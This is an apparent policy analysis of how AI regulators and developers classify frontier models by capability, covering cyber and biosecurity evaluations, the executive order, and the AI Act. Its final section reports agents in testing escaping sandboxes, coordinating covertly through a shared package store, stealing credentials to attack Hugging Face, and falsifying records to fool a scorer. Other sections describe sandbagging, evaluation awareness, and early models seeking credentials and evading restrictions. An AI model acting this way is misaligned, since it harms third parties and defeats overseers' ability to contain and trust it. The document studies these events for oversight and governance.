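| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.4% | 12.0% |

Mythos Preview's rate of full code execution fell from 72.4% to 4.4% with the change, although the table makes the model look unaffected. A threshold based on any success would put the model in the same class both times, while one based on full control might not. The test left out defences including Firefox's process sandbox, a barrier that contains attacks, so these results don't show that the model could take over an ordinary user's browser.

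Outside testers ran Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, which are practice networks with realistic weaknesses. It was the first model to complete one of their private ranges from start to finish. It also solved a simulated attack on a company network that the testers estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. They concluded that it could independently attack at least small business networks with weak security. But it failed on a range that simulated operational technology, which controls physical equipment, and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

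Under OpenAI's definitions, a model with these results would probably reach High. It is less clear whether it would reach Critical, because it found zero-days in major operating systems but failed against well-defended targets.

Anthropic limited access to a group of partners that maintain important software, on terms that restrict them to cybersecurity work. Programs monitor the partners' use but do not block it, because defenders also need to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic thus restricted use to address a danger it had identified by capability.

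Anthropic based the decision on strong test results. The decision did not come from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, as Anthropic stated in a footnote. The policy still has no threshold for cyberattacks, so no such threshold would have stopped the company from releasing the model. The case is good evidence that testing can inform a release decision, but much weaker evidence that written thresholds constrain one.

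### One model in two forms

In June 2026 Anthropic released the next model in the series in two configurations, according to its system card. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and was available only to a small number of trusted partners.

A regulator who classified by capability alone would put Fable and Mythos in the same class, because they are the same underlying model. Anthropic also considers who the user is and what safeguards are in place, and it has kept this arrangement for later versions. With version 5.2, released in November, organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to Anthropic for access to Mythos. This lets defenders use the model's full capabilities, but the public's protection depends on Fable's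 safeguards working and on Anthropic vetting applicants well.

### Why tests can understate ability

A model's score could depend on the stated purpose of the work. Suppose a model completes 60% of a set of coding tasks when the developer calls them product work, but only 40% of the same tasks when the developer calls them research on controlling AI. If the threshold were 50%, the model would exceed it only under the first description.

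The developer might not notice, because a model that deliberately underperforms looks much like one that lacks the skill. Researchers call this sandbagging, and OpenAI listed it among the areas for which it was developing threat models and tests.

Underperformance is an obvious risk in tests of weapons or hacking skills, because they call for help that developers normally train their models to refuse. A helpful-only version should openly refuse less often, but the developer would still have to check that it was not underperforming in less visible ways.

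Models also recognise tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Reviewers found internal signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced something it did, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. These audits mostly concern conduct, so the 43% figure is weak evidence about hidden skill. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) does list the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

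Tests can also underestimate a model's ability for more ordinary reasons. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low. In the outside cyber tests, Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit on how much text it could process, so its results were a minimum estimate of its ability.

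In another example, the Firefox test, Sonnet 4.6 did almost three times as well after Anthropic removed the two most exploitable bugs. Anthropic hypothesises that Sonnet identified those bugs as good targets and kept trying to exploit them, but could not finish the attack. Its score on the original test understated what it could do with the other bugs.

Some dangers appear only in real use. While working inside Anthropic, early versions of Mythos Preview searched for passwords and other credentials and tried to get around restrictions. The company admits it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let its staff use them, because its automated audits were poor at imitating long sessions on networked computers.

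### Loosely worded thresholds

Even a perfect test would not settle whether a model "significantly" helps someone. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading, many models already gave significant help to teams trying to develop new biological weapons, because they made those teams more productive. It said it would probably revise the threshold to match its intentions, and did so in May 2026. The new threshold is whether a model can replace a scarce, world-leading specialist. This is clearer, and probably closer to the real danger. But Anthropic's models had arguably crossed the old threshold before the company rewrote it, so outsiders have to trust its account of what it originally meant.

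The threshold for automated AI research has caused more trouble. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, for reasons that plausibly include automation. This means as much progress in one year as the usual rate would bring in two. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in an ordinary year, for a combined gain of

3 × 3 = 9.

If one year of progress brings a 9-fold gain, two years bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the pace of progress would mean roughly an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not by itself count as doubling the pace, since twice the effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

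In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that AI tools would not cross the threshold if they made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stayed level because other sources of progress were slowing down. It reasoned that the threshold is meant to identify the start of rapid self-improvement, and that a level pace might simply continue. It also admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". A very capable model could therefore stay below the threshold just because researchers were finding fewer new ideas elsewhere.

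Four months later Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, though no released model had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two of the company's documents. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic placed that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. In a share-sale filing the next day, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was less forgiving and headed his discussion "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

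Zinner's reading is more persuasive, but it means that this threshold has largely stopped classifying models and now describes how fast a company is progressing. Testing Mythos 5.2 alone could not establish that. Acting on a forecast allows an early response, but outsiders who doubt the forecast cannot check it by repeating a test.

### Companies judging their own models

Anthropic issued five new versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between February and July 2026. The most important change came in February, with version 3.0. The May 2025 version allowed Anthropic to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter standards are in the second group, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to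 them on its own.

Anthropic argues that one company's pause might make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. The argument is serious, but any leading company could use it to justify continuing. Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. For example, it says it will delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model above the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Competition among the leading developers makes the condition about competitors hard to meet.

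Outside checks are limited. Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers models above the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. A trust that helps oversee the company can also request one. About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

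The other two frameworks have drawn similar criticism. The outside review of Google DeepMind's framework welcomed the latest changes but found it still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, said the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it was vague about how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

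### Acting before a threshold is confirmed

The developers' best reply to these criticisms is that they do not wait for certainty before applying safeguards. Anthropic found it hard to say whether Mythos Preview could significantly help a novice make a known chemical or biological weapon, but it applied the safeguards for that threshold. By September it had judged that a later model, Mythos 5.1, did have this capability. Google DeepMind also says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

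OpenAI did something similar with cyberattacks. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. Staff had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because an inconclusive test becomes a reason for caution. Under the 2025 framework, a Critical model meant halting further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, so the company had a strong commercial reason to avoid the finding. OpenAI made its doubts harder to ignore by publishing them within a day.

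The companies also defend their freedom to revise their rules. Tests go out of date quickly, and Anthropic found that specific lists of future safeguards were too rigid. Critics know what Anthropic changed because it publishes each revision. In February 2026, before the Mythos models, it admitted that ruling out that its models had reached an earlier version of the automated-research threshold was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. This openness makes the frameworks more credible but not binding.

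On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive announced the pause in an essay. The pause is voluntary, so the company can end it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for legislation alongside the company's voluntary steps, and notes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

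### The federal order and the withdrawal of two models

The US government began to intervene in releases itself in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order aimed mainly at the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models. The order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to such models up to 30 days before release. Just Security, a legal journal, notes that it also set up a clearinghouse where companies and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about software vulnerabilities. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, which Just Security says the president could not lawfully have imposed without authority from Congress.

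On 12 June the Commerce Department used another power, export controls, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. A company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to withdraw a model from everyone to comply with such a ban.

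Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. According to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence firm RANE, OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration. The company objected to such a process becoming the long-term default, but said that cooperating was the best way to get wider access.

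Several observers concluded that the voluntary system was a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had actually set up mandatory preapproval, and cited Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the pattern a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

### Classification by unpublished criteria

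The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The framework applies to "covered frontier models", but Conner points out that the public does not know which models those are or who has access to the framework. The Information reported that by early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

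Officials may well be classifying models by capability. They had good reason to worry about hacking after the Mythos Preview results, and the executive order concerns cybersecurity. But without the criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are judging the model's capability or the company. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, suggests that the government was not seriously alarmed by Fable. It links the withdrawal to the administration's long dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude. It also reports Anthropic's view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but not in this way.

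A published threshold would let people examine that suspicion. If the threshold were the ability to attack a company network without human help, for example, researchers could test Fable with its safeguards on and compare it with models that the government had left alone. Developers could also test earlier and plan their safeguards. Now, a developer may learn that its model is too dangerous only when officials contact it, which for Fable happened after release.

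Exact test questions, if published, could end up in a model's training data and make the test useless, and attackers might learn from the results which systems are vulnerable. Officials may also rely on classified information about foreign hackers. But they could still disclose which abilities count, roughly what level of ability is too high, who decides and how a company can appeal. The companies' frameworks are vague and self-serving in places, but because they are public, critics were able to find the gap between Anthropic's system card and its share-sale filing.

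The timing of federal access also leaves a gap. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company released the model to partners. If the federal framework had existed then and the government had received access 30 days before release, Anthropic's staff would already have used the model for 12 days when government testing began.

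## Biological weapons: general assistants and specialised biology models

Two kinds of AI tool could contribute to a biological attack. A general assistant could help a novice make a known pathogen, and a specialised biology model could help an expert design a more dangerous one. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black write in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that biosecurity researchers originally divided the problem this way, saying that assistants "raise the floor" and biology models "raise the ceiling".

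### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers.

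The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received goals but no instructions. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which gives a ratio of

(4/77) ÷ (5/76) ≈ 0.79.

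The AI group did slightly worse, but nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling.

AI seems to have helped more with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference was just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). This estimate is weaker evidence than the main comparison because they added the analysis after completion rates turned out low.

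The tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Their pooled model put the ratio for the three central tasks at 1.32, which would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 8.7%. A standard formula gives the number of people a trial needs in each group to detect such a change:

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

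Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Setting z₁ to 1.645 and z₂ to 0.84 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. The formula then requires roughly 2,000 people per group. Nobody is likely to run a laboratory trial of that size for every new model, so a regulator that waits for statistical proof of a modest uplift will probably never get it.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Laboratory work depends partly on skills that are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. The models also often made mistakes in the task that involved analysing genetic sequences, and novices often can't tell when an answer is wrong. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

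The trial could overstate the danger because the laboratory supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. It could also understate the danger because the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

### Novices at a computer

A second trial found that AI had a far larger effect on tasks people can do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of questions and exercises relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and most did one long coding task, either with or without AI.

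Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The experts could search the internet but not use AI, and they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores. The models alone often outscored the novices using them, so people with more practice could probably get more help from them. Almost 90% of participants said safeguards had given them little difficulty.

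*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the two trials and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is plausible, although the 4.16 and 1.42 figures are not directly comparable because one measures correct answers and the other measures completed experiments. The review adds that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed AI's effect on people's success in growing cells, but all their participants had very little experience.

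### Developers' own trials

Developers have usually tested far fewer people. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. They report that Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, and that this contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that an early controlled trial of GPT-4 found no statistically significant effect. This is only slightly reassuring, because a small trial would often miss a real effect.

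The AI developer Reflection instead compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, a model that was already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used one of the two models to write a plan for reconstructing a virus that could serve as a weapon. Graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. Fewer Beam plans than Kimi plans scored above zero, and the best Beam plan scored lower than the best Kimi plan.

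Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. This goes further than the trial supports, because the sample was small, one result was an extreme outlier, and no one tried the plans in a laboratory. Comparing two models also can't show how much more either one helps than an ordinary internet search. The result is better evidence for the narrower claim that Beam was no more helpful than Kimi K3.

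OpenAI has dealt with weak evidence by applying safeguards early. It treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry even though it had no definitive evidence that the model could give the kind of help the High threshold describes. This makes sense when trials are unlikely to settle the question, but it means a model's class can reflect the developer's caution as much as its test results.

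### Help beyond existing tools

Some people object that a model's knowledge of dangerous biology should not count against it if anyone can get the same help elsewhere, because withholding the model would then inconvenience students and researchers without stopping an attacker. The *Threshold Exceedance Framework* accepts part of this argument by defining material uplift as the increase in an attacker's capability over what they could achieve with other public tools, such as search engines, published research and online forums.

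This is a sound way to treat textbook knowledge. The difficulty is whether the existing tools should include other AI models. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by 20% compared with the model before it. After five releases, the chance has grown by a factor of

1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5,

yet no developer has added more than 20%. A small trial would be very unlikely to detect any of the five increases. Every developer could truthfully report that its model made little difference, while the danger more than doubled.

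A fixed baseline, such as Anthropic's comparison with the tools of 2023, avoids this problem. A comparison with current models, like Reflection's, is still useful for deciding whether to block a release, because it helps show what blocking it would achieve when similar help is already available. Regulators could reasonably use the fixed baseline to classify a model and the comparison with current models to choose the response. If they compared only with current models, a single careless release would lower the standard for every later model, permanently if people could download the weights.

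### Why a list of uses misses the novice

This danger would be hard to write into a list of uses because the tasks in the laboratory trial, such as growing cells and copying DNA, are ordinary in medical research. Like the provider of the chemistry chatbot, the provider of a study assistant has no weapons purpose to declare. A legislator could list biology teaching instead, but that would put duties on many harmless products without identifying the models that give dangerous help.

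Capability categories can cover this case because they depend on tests of the model, so the choice of test matters. Models from mid-2025 helped novices beat experts on several sets of questions, but they made no clear difference to how many novices completed the laboratory work. A developer that relied on the questions would have added safeguards in 2025, while one that required a significant laboratory result might still not have added them.

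Because the danger is so serious, developers should add safeguards when the cheaper computer tests indicate a risk. Laboratory trials could then justify relaxing those safeguards. The drawback is that models posing little real danger would refuse some biologists' requests, at least until the developer had checked who they were.

### Biology models outside both classes

Specialised biology models work with molecules or genetic sequences, and many don't hold conversations. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein shapes, and Evo 2 was trained on genomes. Scientists use such models to study disease and develop drugs. The worry is that an expert could use a powerful enough model to design a more harmful pathogen.

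The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include biological research, so a tool is not classed as high-risk just because it designs proteins. Article 2(6) also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

The rules for general-purpose models may not apply either. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a general-purpose model must have used more than 10^23 operations in training and must be able to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. A model that produces only protein structures does not meet the second condition, however much computing its training used.

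*Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, calls the compute figure indicative and notes that the Commission raised it from the 10^22 given in an earlier working paper. The Commission might therefore classify an unusually broad biology model as general-purpose. But it would have to argue that predicting proteins, genes and cell behaviour amounts to the wide range of distinct tasks expected of a general-purpose model, and a developer could plausibly dispute that.

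If the developer won, the AI Act's provisions on systemic risk would not apply. One criterion for designating models under those provisions mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output. But the Commission can apply the criteria only to models that are already general-purpose, so they don't cover a narrow model that is dangerous in one field.

### The lower threshold in the 2023 US order

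The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, it was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10^26.

Consider a genome model with 20 billion parameters and 5 trillion units of training data. Using the formula for language models as an approximation, its training compute would be

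6 × (2 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Would it cover this model? |
|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, now revoked | 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Yes |
| EU class of general-purpose models | 10^23, plus language, image or video output | Probably not, because it outputs only genetic sequences |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | No |
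| California and New York | 10^26 | No |

The order accounted for a difference between the two kinds of model. A narrow model doesn't have to learn history or programming, so it can become very good at one task with much less computing. Even a threshold of 10^23 operations may be too high to cover some of them. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. Three graduate students built Boltz-1, an open model as accurate as AlphaFold 3, in four months.

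Good data may be a greater obstacle than computing power. The same article estimates that the protein database used to train AlphaFold 2 cost about $12 billion, built up over decades of scientific work. If dangerous abilities also depend on rare data, a compute threshold measures the cheaper input. Righetti and colleagues think data may well be the main constraint, but they are uncertain, and the answer probably differs from one biological problem to another.

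### Proposals for specialised tools

Current proposals for these tools rely less on compute and more on who gets access. Righetti and colleagues want developers of powerful biology models to verify users' identities, so that legitimate researchers can use the full model. They also want safety tests before developers publish a model's weights. More than 100 researchers have endorsed such tests, but the tests are voluntary and fewer than 2.5% of releases have had them, so regulators have very little basis for classifying these models.

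Identity checks work only while the developer controls access. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model, and developers can't rely on having removed dangerous material from its training data, because other people can train it further. Righetti and colleagues therefore favour two controls outside the model:

- companies that make DNA to order would have to screen orders for dangerous sequences;
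- researchers would need approval to use the most worrying new datasets, under a proposed system of biosecurity levels for data.

Screening applies to attackers whichever AI tool they used, and even if they used none. It needs regular updates because current systems can miss novel designs. Data controls would apply before anyone trains a model, but they can do little about data that is already public. Neither control requires a regulator to decide whether a model is general-purpose, which is becoming harder.

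### General models that design proteins

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general models could design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five target proteins. OpenAI's partner tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound their targets, including at least one for each target, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026).

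GPT-6.2 relied on specialised models to supply the amino-acid sequences for its shapes and to help choose which designs to test. The news report compares the 10.9% with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The gap suggests that the specialist was still ahead, although results from separate experiments are hard to compare. Binding is only an early step towards a useful drug, and it is weak evidence of whether a model could design a weapon.

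In a second test, the models rewrote parts of existing proteins, which is easier than designing proteins from scratch. For nanobodies (small relatives of antibodies), 128 of 182 new sequences (70%) bound their targets. For fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 (66%) did.

OpenAI's newest internal model may already outperform RFdiffusion on MotifBench, a computer benchmark for designing proteins around a required feature. 43.7% of the internal model's designs met the criteria, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, so the gap between the two OpenAI models suggests rapid progress, although no laboratory has yet confirmed the internal model's result.

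General assistants can also operate and build specialised tools. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and running protein-design workflows. An assistant like this could let a novice run a program that previously required an expert, and could let an expert try many more designs. Righetti and colleagues therefore want assistant developers to test whether their models can modify or create biology tools, as well as answer biology questions.

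OpenAI also trains its general models further for life-science work. It built GPT-Rosalind-5.5 from GPT-5.5 and rated the new model High but below Critical in biology and chemistry. The 2023 order's lower threshold would probably not have applied to such a model, because general models learn mostly from data other than biological sequences. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers the successor model, lists tests of both laboratory troubleshooting and predicting how proteins function, so one assessment now covers both kinds of ability.

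It helps regulators in one respect when a general-purpose model learns to design proteins, because the duties its provider already has extend to the new ability. In the EU, those duties include assessing the weapons risk. The developer of a separate program that designs proteins equally well could have no such duties. An attacker could use that program through an assistant, so a company that tests its assistant without access to such tools may underestimate what the two can do together.

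## The 2026 Hugging Face incident: a model that was still being tested

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model behind most of the activity had no customers, and OpenAI never intended to release it. Most of the schemes described so far start to apply when a company sells or releases something, so the incident shows how they handle a danger that arises before then.

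### How the agents got out

The problem began during training, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI runs agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computers meant to keep them from affecting anything outside. On 8 May one agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files, which was impossible because its sandbox had no internet access. OpenAI had not intended this. The agent tried to break out and failed, but it left a file in an internal store of software packages that many agents shared. Four days later another agent used the store to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into an unauthorised message board. By 26 May agents had exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet.

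An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, before the leaders handling the response understood what the message board meant. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

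The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to obtain a hidden code. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the new message board. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some inferred that Hugging Face might hold useful material.

They found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and combined them with previously unknown flaws in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, obtained internal credentials and copied four private code repositories. They went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters of computers in under 13 hours. Dubach (2026) adds in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that they reached five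 customer datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that they also used accounts on four other services. On 19 July they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, with the help of AI that sorts its security alerts. In its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026, the company said it had told law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. It had tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It used an open-weight Chinese model instead.

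OpenAI's own alert, on 19 July, concerned its internal network. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and the two companies concluded they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI learned that its agents were involved nine days after the first break-in.

### What outside researchers added

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the July message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task but gave the others useful information.

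The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to generate the hidden codes, but they assumed the scorer would reject a code obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version didn't check for this, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained small falsified records of what an agent had done. Regulators and developers rely on those records in any scheme that classifies models by test results. The falsifications were meant to fool the scorer, not people, but they could mislead a person reading the transcript just as easily.

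The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier events in training and OpenAI's handling of the incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the researchers say it withheld nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

Other researchers found that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there, mostly to message one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. Anthropic and Google have also disclosed that models being tested got into the systems of outside organisations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

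### How each scheme would have classified the model

A regulator using the EU's list of high-risk uses would have had nothing to classify. OpenAI was not selling the model, so it had not declared an intended purpose for it. The agents' actual task, hacking software in a test, is not on the list.

| Scheme | Would the internal model have had a class before July? |
|---|---|
| EU list of high-risk uses | No. It had no listed use and was not for sale. |
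| EU class of models with systemic risk | Disputed. It was probably capable enough, but OpenAI had not put it on the market. |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Probably not. The Act may cover only AI that a developer provides to others. |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if OpenAI trained it with more than 10^26 operations. |
| US federal framework | Probably not. The government gets access before a release, and OpenAI planned none. |
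| OpenAI's own framework | Yes, once tests had shown its hacking ability. |

OpenAI's framework fits the danger best because it has thresholds for cyberattacks. But a developer has to test a model before applying those thresholds, and OpenAI was running ExploitGym for this reason. It had turned off the filters in customers' versions so that the results would show the model's full ability. This is a sound way to measure capability, but it made the test more dangerous. A scheme that classifies models by capability therefore needs rules for the tests.

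### The AI Act's exemption for research and testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Without this exemption, a university group or a start-up might have to meet product rules for every experiment. Read literally, the exemption also allows a developer to run very dangerous tests without falling under the Act.

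The exemption ends when a company starts to use the model, even if only its own staff have access. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of the Act that would bring internal deployment within its scope, then tests them against the exemptions. On one reading, a company that makes a system available for its own use in the EU has put it into service. Apollo Research, the safety organisation where Pistillo works, reads Article 2(8) as covering only the stage before any deployment, internal or external.

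The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models support part of this view. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the guidelines count a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes most of the code for a company's chatbot could qualify. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) connects the issue to models that help build their successors, since that work often happens entirely inside the company.

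OpenAI says only a few of its staff used the internal model, and only for research, so this use probably doesn't count as internal deployment under the guidelines. Other models will be harder to classify, because a company can test a model and use it to write production code on the same day.

### The dispute over escaped models

Reuters reported that the European Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July. On 2 August the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and on 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

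Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. A Commission official replied that the Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports both positions and the Commission's comparison to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

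The comparison explains why regulators want this power, but not why the Act gives it to them. Under the Act, a provider places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use. OpenAI did not supply its internal model to Hugging Face, which was trying to keep the agents out. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) interviewed Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels. Gori describes the Act as product legislation and sees no consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

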